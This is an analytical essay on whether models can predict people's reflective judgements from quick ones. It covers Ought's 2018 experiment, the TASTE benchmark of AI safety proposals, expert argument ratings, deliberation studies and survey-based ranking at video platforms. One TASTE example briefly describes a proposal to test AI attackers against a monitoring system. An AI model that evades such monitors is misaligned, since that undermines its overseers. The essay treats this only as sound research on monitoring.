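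The same rows show how much probability people gave to the correct side. If a person puts probability s on the right answer, the all-knowing model's error is (1 − s)² and the constant guess's error is (s − 0.5)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − s. On estimation questions the average difference was 0.216 − 0.138 = 0.078, so people put an average of 67% on the right answer, compared with 64.5% on political claims.

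The row above is for another model that is given the correct answers, but this one predicts people's average answer to true or false items, which allows for their uncertainty. It beat every real model on political claims, so more accurate factual information would have helped the real models there. On estimation questions the best real model beat it by 0.013, probably because other people's answers indicate how hard or misleading a question is, which can't be inferred from the correct answer alone.

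### Whether the quick labels helped

All of the reported training runs included quick labels, and masking removed only slow and medium ones. The comparison between columns therefore shows how losing slow labels affects a model, but not what the quick labels contributed. The paper reports no run trained only on the slow labels that remained after masking. It also gives no score for copying a person's quick answer, which is the obvious baseline wherever that answer was available.

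The most useful missing comparison is with a model trained only on full-length answers that took the same total time to collect. The time spent under heavy masking would have been enough to collect such answers for about a tenth of the question-person pairs. If that model did equally well, there would be no reason to collect quick labels separately.

In the pilot, Evans compared different ways of spending a fixed budget. One mix consisted mostly of the quickest answers, and another included more answers from people who had taken their time. He concluded that time for research or calculation helps models. However, the pilot had only 500 questions of each kind, and its models were predicting the ground truth. The best mix for that may not be the best for predicting what Alice will say. The pilot also had a model that used only features of the question, without any human answers, but its target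 was also the ground truth.

### The team's diagnosis

Evans and colleagues blamed three main problems. The first was that slow and quick answers were too similar, which leaves a model with little to learn about reflection. They recommended tasks that need more thought and research, and where a little extra work gives a slightly better answer, because people are reluctant to spend five more minutes if that is unlikely to improve their answer.

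The team also could not distinguish real differences in accuracy between people from noise. To test for them, they ranked people by accuracy on a random half of the data and checked how the same people did on the other half. The best two thirds of participants might all have been equally good. Half the participants had answered five questions or fewer, which is too few to show whether someone is better at science than at sport. The team suggested collecting many more answers from each person and adding practice questions.

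They thought part of the problem was that probabilities about true-or-false questions carry little information. People answered easy questions with 95–100% confidence and hard ones with 50–55%, and they generally gave true statements a probability between 60% and 100%. That last observation is hard to reconcile with the results. If people had always put at least 60% on the right answer, their squared error could not have exceeded 0.16, yet it was 0.216 and 0.242. A fair number of slow answers must have been well on the wrong side of 50%, and it would have been valuable to predict which ones.

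Finally, the dataset had too few questions for a model to learn to tell from the wording which ones people find hard. The test set also drew on the same people and questions as the training set. A model that depends on other people's answers to a question can't predict anything about a question nobody has answered, and those are the predictions a developer would most want.

Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) reports that two team members tried to predict people's slow answers by hand from the training data. They found it very hard and did about as well as a simple model, which suggests that the algorithms had not missed any obvious pattern, though two people are a small sample. The update also says that the project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for relatively little scientific gain.

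Ought still thought the problem was important, but decided to wait until it could use data from its work on factored cognition, which splits a hard question into small pieces for different people to answer. That data would have been slow to collect, since in early trials, reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5–10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours. Ought was no longer actively working on machine learning projects by the end of the year, according to its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018).

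### What language models change

Modern language models largely remove the problem with the wording of questions. They have already learned from vast amounts of text, so they can make sense of a question about a blue whale's weight without thousands of labelled examples, and they can respond to questions that no reviewer has seen. Later predictors could therefore start from the text of an item instead of a table of other people's answers.

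Evans and colleagues expected a strong reasoning model to improve predictions by working out the truth, but their figures suggest the gain would be limited. On political claims, knowing every verdict and people's average response to true and false items would have cut the error from 0.123 to 0.112. On estimation questions, knowing the truth would have done no better than the best model with all the slow labels. A model could gain more by combining the truth with an estimate of how difficult people find each question. It would also have to avoid assuming that people know what it knows, as the all-knowing model did.

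Political fact-checking also remained difficult for language models long after 2018. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Models that reasoned at length did little better than standard ones, and web search helped only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled the average score. Those models are over a year old, and newer ones may find the evidence more reliably. Still, the result suggests that access to the right source mattered more than extra reasoning, as it often does for human reviewers.

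How much quick and slow answers differ depends on the task and the reflection prompt, so better models do not increase the difference. They also cannot recover a person's settled views from five noisy answers. Collecting more data may not be enough either. *Agree or Disagree* used over 100,000 judgements on more than 2,000 assertions, about 50 per assertion, but its best predictions of individuals were only slightly better than always guessing the majority view.

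Cheating was already a difficulty for the team, and language models have made it easier. In 2018 a participant who wanted to cheat on an estimation question had to look up each quantity and do the sum. Now she can paste the question into a chatbot, and the label would record the chatbot's judgement instead of her own.

Language models also make it easier to use richer data. Evans proposed recording how people deliberate, including their scratchpads and search histories, so that a model could learn to predict slow answers without starting from a quick answer. The 2018 algorithms worked on tables of probabilities and could not use such records, but a language model can take a reviewer's notes as input.

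## Language models as predictors of reflective answers

Since the 2018 project, researchers have used language models to predict experts' views after a discussion, individuals' views after a conversation about their own values, and the opinions of whole panels. Few of these studies check whether the model predicts more accurately than simply reusing the reviewer's quick answer.

### Research proposals judged before and after discussion

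Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher will prefer. Nobody can look up the right answer to such a question, so the test relies on reviewers' preferences. The team collected them in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote 135 short proposals, three in response to each of 45 questions.
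2. Ten AI safety researchers acted as reviewers. Four of them scored each proposal alone, from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence in each set of three scores as weak, medium or strong.
3. The four reviewers formed two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and the reviewers then revised their scores.
4. The team checked how often one reviewer's preferences matched those of the two reviewers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

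One question was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers hadn't thought to test. One proposal was to compare two AI attackers, one that had only read the system's specification and one that had also seen records of its own earlier work inside the system. A reviewer had to judge whether the difference between the two was worth measuring and whether the experiment would detect it.

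Reviewers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The revised scores are reflective judgements, but reviewers with time to look up related work might have revised them again.

### What discussion did to agreement

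According to the paper's summary, discussion and filtering by confidence together raised the agreement rate from 53% to 68%. The 53% covers all preferences before discussion, and the 68% covers only those that reviewers felt strongly confident about afterwards. The table separates the two changes, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Reviewer's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
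|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Overall, agreement fell slightly after discussion. It rose only among strongly confident preferences, by 9 points. Even if all these comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error on that rise would be about 16 points, so chance could easily explain it. One reviewer supplied 30 of the 58 strongly confident preferences left after excluding ties. Other reviewers agreed with 62% of those 30, compared with 59% of all that reviewer's preferences before discussion.

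Discussion may have helped reviewers tell which of their judgements would hold up. Before discussion, agreement was 10 points higher for strongly confident preferences than for medium ones, and afterwards it was 26 points higher. A reviewer who learns that she misread a proposal can correct her score or lower her confidence, and either would make the remaining confident preferences more reliable. We can't tell from the figures how much of the 9-point rise came from better judgements and how much from reviewers lowering their confidence in doubtful ones.

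Pairs of proposals written for different questions give somewhat stronger evidence. Often no outside reviewer had scored both proposals, so the team compared a score for each from a reviewer outside the relevant discussion. Among confident preferences with a gap of at least 2 points, agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% after it. With medium confidence it rose only from 52% to 56%, and with weak confidence it stayed at 48%. However, the confident comparisons (270 before and 135 after) use some proposals many times, so they provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

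Discussion might also help just by combining two people's scores, which averaging could do without a meeting. Baig and colleagues tested this by averaging each strongly confident reviewer's first scores with those of the discussion partner. Agreement was 57%, compared with 59% for the confident reviewer alone and 68% after discussion. They concluded that discussion adds something averaging doesn't. That is plausible, but the averaged scores gave only 44 comparisons, and only reviewers in the discussion group could update their confidence. A fairer test would compare all three methods on the same pairs of proposals.

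### Why the reviewers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One reviewer misread the proposal | 17% |
| One reviewer didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
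| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and ignorance of earlier work account for about a quarter of the disagreements, and a careful second reading or a literature search could remove many of these disagreements. Differences in what reviewers expect and how they weigh criteria account for 44%. Discussion can reveal these differences without resolving them. In one case, a reviewer liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, and her partner disliked it because it wasn't new. They explained their reasons and kept their rankings. To predict both of their revised scores, a model would need information about how much each reviewer values novelty.

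### How well models predicted the preferences

For the benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a reviewer had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart after discussion, with strong confidence, and that reviewer's preference is treated as the correct answer. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs, but a single reviewer supplied the correct answers for 38 pairs. Other reviewers expressed a preference in 85 pairs and agreed with the correct answer in 77% of those, which the paper uses as its estimate of human accuracy.

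The estimate is rough, ranging from 70% to 82% when the team dropped surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule. Baig and colleagues report in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another reviewer had scored both proposals. The figures may be somewhat too high because the team used the same agreement data to justify its filters.

Each of 19 models read the reviewers' instructions and two proposals, then gave a probability that the reviewer had scored the first one higher. Fable 5 got 60% of the pairs right, Kimi K3 59% and Grok 4.5 58%. The lowest score was 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 models had guessed at random and independently, the best would probably still have scored close to 60%.

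Some results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, a difference of about 11 pairs. It also scored 62% on the 52 pairs left after the team removed the four most common proposals, compared with a human estimate of about 70% on those pairs. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, so later models may do better.

The team found that models were sensitive to the order of the proposals. Reversing the order changed one model's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average. The models most affected by order also tended to be less accurate, even though the team averaged each model's answers over both orders.

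Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Reviewers were told to judge the ideas instead, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on how well they answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time on the 74 pairs with different questions and 31% of the time on the 18 pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three pairs each.

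The models also seem to have had useful information that they didn't use in their predictions. When the team asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers correlated with the reviewers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own predictions. Their answers about importance matched their predictions closely but the reviewers' preferences only weakly. Training on even a modest number of reflective labels might teach a model to give novelty more weight.

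The team came closest to such training when it showed models reviewers' scores and comments on 30 other questions, from both before and after discussion. Adding these examples to the instructions raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Models often picked up reviewers' habits from the examples. In one justification, a model described a reviewer as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3". Baig and colleagues regard such shortcuts as a flaw. They are a flaw when the aim is to measure research judgement, but a reviewer's habits are legitimate evidence for predicting what that reviewer will say.

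Two other tests of research judgement use different targets. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared the next steps that models chose for a project with those its authors had proposed. The models' disagreements with the authors mostly persisted when the prompt asked about the authors' preferences. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models proposed similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete plans. Published work is a poor substitute for labels collected before and after reflection. Researchers may think for months about what to do next, but their choices also depend on money, data and colleagues.

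### Expert ratings of philosophical arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing a model with reviewers' own first answers. It contains expert ratings of 951 critiques of short arguments, many of them philosophical. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while the language model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

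To see how far ratings would change on reflection, four experts rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed and revised their ratings over seven or eight hours of meetings, and partly in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself, not because others disagreed. The table shows the average gap between each set of ratings and the experts' average final rating, so lower is better. The gap combines several scores, with half the weight on the overall score.

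| Ratings | Gap from the average final rating |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, final | 0.058–0.069 |
| Individual experts, first | 0.081–0.127 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Every expert's first ratings predicted the group's average final ratings better than GPT-5, the best model tested. However, the experts had an advantage, because each expert's own final rating made up between a sixth and a quarter of that average. The measure also penalises a model for being consistently too generous, which a few labelled examples might correct. A second measure, based only on how the critiques ranked, also favoured the experts, but its margin of error for GPT-5 was too large for a firm conclusion. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so a newer model might do better.

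Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, which narrowed the gap between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see several language models' verdicts while rechecking, but thought most of the benefit came from checking her own work. This result comes from one person who helped set the final average, but it suggests that rechecking alone can bring an expert much closer to the conclusion of a long discussion.

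### Learning a person's criteria through dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that prompts a person to reflect and then predicts that person's judgements. In their first study, 21 people watched a blue character pick apples among three grey ones, each with its own quarter of a small orchard, and decided whether the blue one behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable crash. The procedure had these steps:

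1. The system shows the person a few varied examples, and the person says what is right or wrong with each.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider. In the orchard, one feature might be whether the character stays in its own quarter.
3. The person explains why each feature does or doesn't matter, and can revise the earlier comments if the exchange has changed their mind.
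4. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks for a judgement and an explanation.
5. The language model reads the whole conversation and predicts how the person will label new examples.

The system measures its uncertainty about an example as

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If a model gives "respectful" a probability of 55% and "disrespectful" 45%, the uncertainty is 0.9. At 95% and 5%, the uncertainty is 0.1, so there is little reason to ask.

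After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 examples, and the researchers tested the predictions on 20 of them. They compared the system with a simpler version that collected comments on examples but never offered hypotheses or alternatives. In the first study, the full system predicted 68% of labels correctly and the simpler version 59%, with both labels weighted equally because one was more common. In the second study, the full system predicted 65% correctly and the simpler version 53%, but with nine people the gain could be from 4 to 27 points.

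Everyone labelled the examples only after the dialogue, so these results don't show that reflection changed anyone's judgement, although some participants said in interviews that their idea of respect had developed. The full system was given a longer conversation, in which the person had explicitly accepted or rejected particular features, so the gain may have come from the model's extra information about the person rather than from anything the person learned. People's labels would also become easier for the model to predict if they adopted features it had suggested.

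People also made the target labels quickly. In the first study, they spent about 16 minutes on the dialogue and then labelled 50 examples in less than 14 minutes, or about 16 seconds each. They had reflected on their criteria but hadn't reflected on each example.

In the second study, an ordinary small neural network trained on 30 labels from each person did better than the dialogue, correctly predicting 79% of the remaining labels. At the speed people worked, 30 labels would take about seven minutes, less than half the average time for the dialogue. In the first study, the same approach reached only 59%, compared with 68% for the dialogue. Blair and colleagues conclude that dialogue is most useful when people's values differ widely and labels are scarce. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and a current one might predict much more accurately from the same conversations.

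### Reconstructing missing reasons

Most datasets contain reviewers' verdicts without their reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing reasons with a language model. For each item, they had the model generate 16 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a rating, and kept the first that matched the human rating. They then trained a smaller model to produce both the reasoning and the rating.

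They tested this on eight kinds of rating, including the quality of short stories, student essays, translations and chatbot answers. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put all items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows the averages.

| Smaller model | Kendall's tau | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.197 | 2.193 |
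| Trained on ratings alone | 0.191 | 2.348 |
| Trained on reasoning and ratings | 0.281 | 1.752 |

If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.281 means the model ordered about 64% of pairs the same way people did, compared with 60% without extra training. The gain was uneven, and tau for how engaging a story was fell from 0.275 to 0.048, perhaps because there were too few good examples. The researchers also used the reconstructed reasoning to write clearer rating instructions for four larger models, which raised their average tau from 0.316 to 0.361 without extra training.

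The reconstructed reasons may have little to do with what reviewers thought. On a five-point scale, a model that picks ratings at random has a 97% chance of matching the reviewer's rating at least once in 16 attempts, so a match is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is the same as the reviewer's. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is useful for training.

For reflective judgements, the method is limited by the quality of its labels. If reviewers answered in haste, the model learns plausible reasons for hasty verdicts, much as people in the experiment with swapped preferences defended answers they hadn't chosen. A developer could instead use labels that reviewers gave after reflection. It would be better still if reviewers recorded their reasons on a small number of items, so that the developer could check whether the model's reconstructed reasons resemble them.

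### Predicting the views of a group

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, the best-known system that predicts how people will respond during a deliberation. It is designed to write statements that a divided group would endorse. Participants write their opinions on a political or social question. A language model then drafts several group statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. The group criticises the statement with the most predicted support, and the system revises it.

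In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which tested an earlier version of the system, gives some idea of how much the predictions contributed. Participants agreed more with statements chosen by predicted approval than with statements the same language model produced without this selection. The improvement was about a third as large as the one from training the model on good examples.

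The reward model predicts whether people will approve of a text they are about to read, not what they will think about the issue after deliberation. People on opposite sides of an issue can approve of the same summary. Participants often changed their views, and Tessler and colleagues report that groups tended to converge, but the system didn't predict whose views would change or by how much.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) attempted a forecast of this kind by simulating a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. It gave language models the records of real survey respondents, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The simulated citizens read summaries and debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

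| | At the start | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| First simulation | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| Second simulation | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |

The simulations missed the panel's final figure by 15.0 and 14.2 points, whereas assuming that the panel wouldn't change its views would have missed it by 2.2. Letting the simulated citizens hear each other's arguments was also not consistently better than having each one reason alone. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a different fault, which could mislead a developer who used simulated discussions to predict which questions people would come to agree on.

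Individual members of the real panel may have moved much more than its small net shift suggests. In three large deliberative polls, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants changed positions relative to one another instead of all shifting the same way. The support that people heard or expressed for a proposal during discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers gave good reasons. This helps to explain changes afterwards, but a developer who wants to avoid holding the discussion won't have a transcript of it. People's positions also moved towards the average, and did so nearly as much in the control groups. A model could therefore predict some of the change by making extreme first answers milder, without learning anything about deliberation.

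*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured the change that Blair and colleagues left out. Participants gave their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after an AI-guided reflection, and again after a group discussion. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.42 points during the reflection, compared with 0.24 in the control group. But the control group moved more during the discussion (0.70 compared with 0.55), and total movement was almost identical in the two groups.

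More than half of the movement after AI-guided reflection would therefore probably have happened without it. A model that predicted all 0.42 points correctly would mostly be predicting ordinary drift. A developer also has to decide which answer to predict, since opinions after solitary reflection can be quite different from opinions after discussion.

### A test for predictors

A convincing predictor has to beat two simple baselines on reflective judgements that weren't in its training data. The first copies the reviewer's quick answer, which works well when most answers don't change on reflection. The second uses another quick answer from the same reviewer, which helps average out random errors.

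Suppose reviewers give yes-or-no answers to 1,000 items and change 150 of them on reflection. Copying the quick answers predicts 850 of the reflective answers correctly, so a model that gets 80% right from the text alone does worse than copying. Now suppose a model sees the quick answers, predicts that 100 of them will change, and is right about 60. It gets 850 + 60 − 40 = 870. If it were right about only 40, it would get 830. To beat copying, it must be right about more than half of the changes it predicts, even though only 15% of answers change.

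Such a gain is hard to detect because the model and the quick answers differ on only 100 items, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would happen by chance about 6% of the time. On a benchmark the size of TASTE, the same model would get about two more pairs right than the quick answers.

Comparing the two quick answers shows how many answers would have changed without reflection, as the repeat ratings of AI answers did. A disagreement between them is also an easily obtained sign that the reflective answer may differ from the first. A predictor should identify the answers that will change more accurately than this sign does.

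For scores, the second quick answer sets a much stricter standard. Take the invented figures from the budget calculation, in which quick scores are 5 points too high and have a standard deviation of 20, while reflective scores are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 10. If all the random errors are independent, the expected squared errors in predicting a reflective score are as follows:

| Prediction | Expected squared error |
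|---|---|
| One quick score | 25 + 400 + 100 = 525 |
| Average of two quick scores | 25 + 200 + 100 = 325 |
| The correct score | 100 |

A model with an error of 400 is much more accurate than a single quick score, but less accurate than the average of two quick scores from the same reviewer. No model's error can be expected to fall below 100, because the reflective scores contain that much random error. If the errors in the reviewer's two quick scores have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the error much less, and the average has an error of 485, which is higher than the model's.

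If reviewers stick to their quick answers, as some seemed to in the headline experiment, copying those answers will seem to predict reflective ones better than it does. Researchers could leave several weeks between the quick and reflective answers, and have a separate group of reviewers give only reflective ones as a check. They should also test the model on new items and new reviewers.

Baig and colleagues already have the data for part of this test. Their reviewers gave 1,071 overall scores, counting those before and after discussion, so anyone with access to the dataset could check whether a model predicts the revised scores better than the reviewers' first scores do. The dataset can't be used for the other comparison, because nobody scored the proposals a second time without a discussion in between.

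## Deployed systems that survey users and predict their replies

Large video platforms already collect a small number of survey answers and train models to predict the rest, although each answer takes seconds rather than minutes. The usual procedure has these steps:

1. The platform records what everyone clicks on, watches, likes and shares. These signals serve as quick judgements.
2. It asks a small sample of viewers about a particular video, for instance whether it was worth their time.
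3. It trains a model to predict the replies from the recorded behaviour and from information about the viewer and the video.
4. The model predicts a reply for every viewer and candidate video, and videos with better predicted replies move up the ranking.

Major platforms commonly survey users about individual items. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, five of which already used such surveys.

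### YouTube's valued watchtime

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) explains how YouTube came to rely on surveys. The system first used clicks, but people often clicked on videos that weren't what the title promised. In 2012 YouTube added viewing time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Viewing time was also misleading, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos when they would rather have done something else. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly with surveys.

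YouTube's surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". A viewer who gives two stars to a 40-minute compilation and five stars to a ten-minute lesson has 50 minutes of watchtime but only ten of valued watchtime. Most viewings produce no rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict how each viewer would have replied. It keeps some replies out of the training data and compares them with the model's predictions. This is a sound test, but the post gives no accuracy figures.

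YouTube doesn't want to recommend some videos even when viewers are satisfied with them, such as videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, trained evaluators follow published guidelines to assess factors such as the speaker's reputation and whether the content is misleading. YouTube then trains a model on their assessments and applies it to every video. These assessments are probably closer to reflective judgements than star ratings are, because the evaluators work through specific questions. But they are other people's judgements, so they don't show what the viewer would think on reflection.

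YouTube still uses surveys, which its help page lists among eight primary signals. In a September 2026 interview, covered in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that the weight of each signal varies between people and from moment to moment. *Recommendations*, YouTube's current public overview, mentions satisfaction surveys but not valued watchtime or the prediction model, so it is unclear how closely the present system resembles the one from 2021.

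### Meta's survey model for Reels

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the User True Interest Survey model, which helps rank short videos on Facebook. Meta asks viewers in randomly selected sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta receives thousands of replies a day and weights them to correct for differences between the people who reply and those who don't.

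It then reduces each reply to yes or no and trains a small model on the results. The small model takes as inputs the main ranking system's existing predictions of how a viewer will behave, so it only has to learn how behaviour relates to stated interest. This requires far fewer replies than learning about viewers and videos from scratch. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down.

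Meta compared the model with an earlier rule that inferred interest from behaviour:

| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: replies predicted correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: confirmed matches that were predicted | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures also reveal how often viewers said that a video matched their interests. If p is the share of replies that count as a match, then

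error rate = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

Both columns give a p of about 39%, so always predicting "no match" would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. The survey model is right about 11 percentage points more often than that, so it has learned something about viewers' replies. But viewers say that more than a third of the videos it predicts as matches are not matches.

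Meta also ran a randomised comparison with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. This is good evidence that a predictor of survey replies can change what people see and how they rate it. However, Meta trained the model on survey replies and also used survey ratings as a measure of success. If people tend to give high ratings to videos that flatter their self-image, the model would learn to recommend such videos and the ratings would rise.

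### Who replies

Neither company's account gives a reply rate, but researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou do. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a survey appears on about 0.5% of video views and that viewers click on fewer than 2% of these surveys, which amounts to less than one reply for every 10,000 views. A YouTube product manager quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* said that the company sends out millions of surveys a month but often gets too few replies about any one video to be useful to its creator.

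Even when a platform picks viewers at random to survey, those viewers decide whether to answer. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok tries to correct for the resulting bias. A second model predicts each viewer's chance of replying, and the main model weights each reply by one divided by that chance.

Suppose 1,000 keen viewers and 1,000 casual ones see a survey about a video. Among the keen viewers, 80% like the video and 10% reply. Among the casual viewers, 40% like it and 2% reply. The platform receives 100 replies from keen viewers and 20 from casual ones. Of these 120 replies, 88 (73%) are favourable, but 60% of all 2,000 viewers like the video. Counting each keen viewer's reply 10 times and each casual viewer's reply 50 times corrects the estimate to (800 + 400) / 2,000, or 60%.

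The correction works here because casual viewers are equally likely to reply whether or not they like the video. Suppose instead that those who like it are more willing to answer, so 14 of the 20 casual replies are favourable. The weighted estimate would be 75%, and nothing in the replies would reveal the mistake. With TikTok's correction, the model gave a disliked video a higher dislike score than another video about 77% of the time, compared with 74% without it. But that test used people who had replied, so it can't show how well the model predicts the views of people who never do. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may answer at random.

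Predictions of individual replies can be weak even when the platform finds them useful. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual replies. A correlation of 0.2 removes only 4% of the squared error left by always predicting the average reply. (Meta's figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 for its yes-or-no replies.)

Predictions don't need to be very accurate to be useful for ranking, because a ranking system selects from a large pool. If ratings and predictions follow a bell curve and their correlation is only 0.2, the 10% of videos with the highest predicted ratings would have true ratings about 0.35 standard deviations above average. That could be a worthwhile gain over billions of recommendations, but such weak predictions would be of little help to a developer who wanted to know what a particular reviewer would think of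 a particular answer.

### How much thought a reply contains

Survey answers, unlike clicks, record how people assess what they have just watched, so they can reveal differences between behaviour and preference. Participants in a Mozilla Foundation study described watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they did not want YouTube to recommend in future. A low rating could record that wish even when viewing time would suggest the opposite.

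The reply still involves very little reflection. Kuaishou's survey appears while a video is still playing, after at least seven seconds or half its length, and asks whether the viewer is satisfied with it. Answering takes one tap. Meta's researchers placed their survey over the feed immediately after a video, so that the experience would still be fresh. That timing suits measuring an immediate reaction, but a viewer who would regret an hour of scrolling the next morning has no chance to say so. As a partial check, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) suggests seeing whether survey ratings rise or fall as sessions get longer. If they fell, more time on the platform would be a poor sign of value.

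Survey replies could differ from clicks because the survey asks a different question, rather than because viewers gave it more thought. To separate the two explanations, a platform could ask some viewers the same survey question again a week later, with the video in front of them and a few minutes to think. It would also need a comparison group that answered again without the extra time.

The wording matters too. A person who is trying to give up gambling can truthfully say that a betting video matches her interests. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions at Meta in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 replies to each. One was the question about interests, another was "Was this video worth your time?", and the last asked how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like it. They then tested which replies helped a model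 predict whether people would come back the next day:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| With "worth your time" replies | 78.0% |
| With interest replies | 78.2% |
| With likelihood-of-return replies | 83.0% |

The researchers preferred the question about returning and built a ranking model to predict the answers. This is a reasonable choice for a company that wants people to return, but it shows how commercial interests can influence which judgement a model learns to predict. Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to asking for a considered verdict, but it did not improve the forecast. People may accurately predict that they will return tomorrow even if they dislike the habit. If viewers partly construct their preferences when asked, the choice of question also helps determine what they say they want.

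The companies' interests don't always conflict with their users'. In a 14-day randomised test of the return model, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week test cannot show whether users benefit in the long run. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, despite its statements about satisfaction. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because YouTube doesn't publish the weights it gives to surveys and viewing time.

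Even with full access to the data, researchers could not conclude from rising survey scores that people endorse their feeds. The 2024 workshop concluded that changes to ranking seldom affect people's overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A more direct test would randomly assign people to several months of a feed ranked either by behaviour or by predicted survey replies. Each person would then see a summary of how they had spent their time, take a day to think about it, and say whether they wanted the feed to stay the same. A platform could run this test on a few thousand users at little cost compared with an experiment on 10 million.

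### From videos to AI answers

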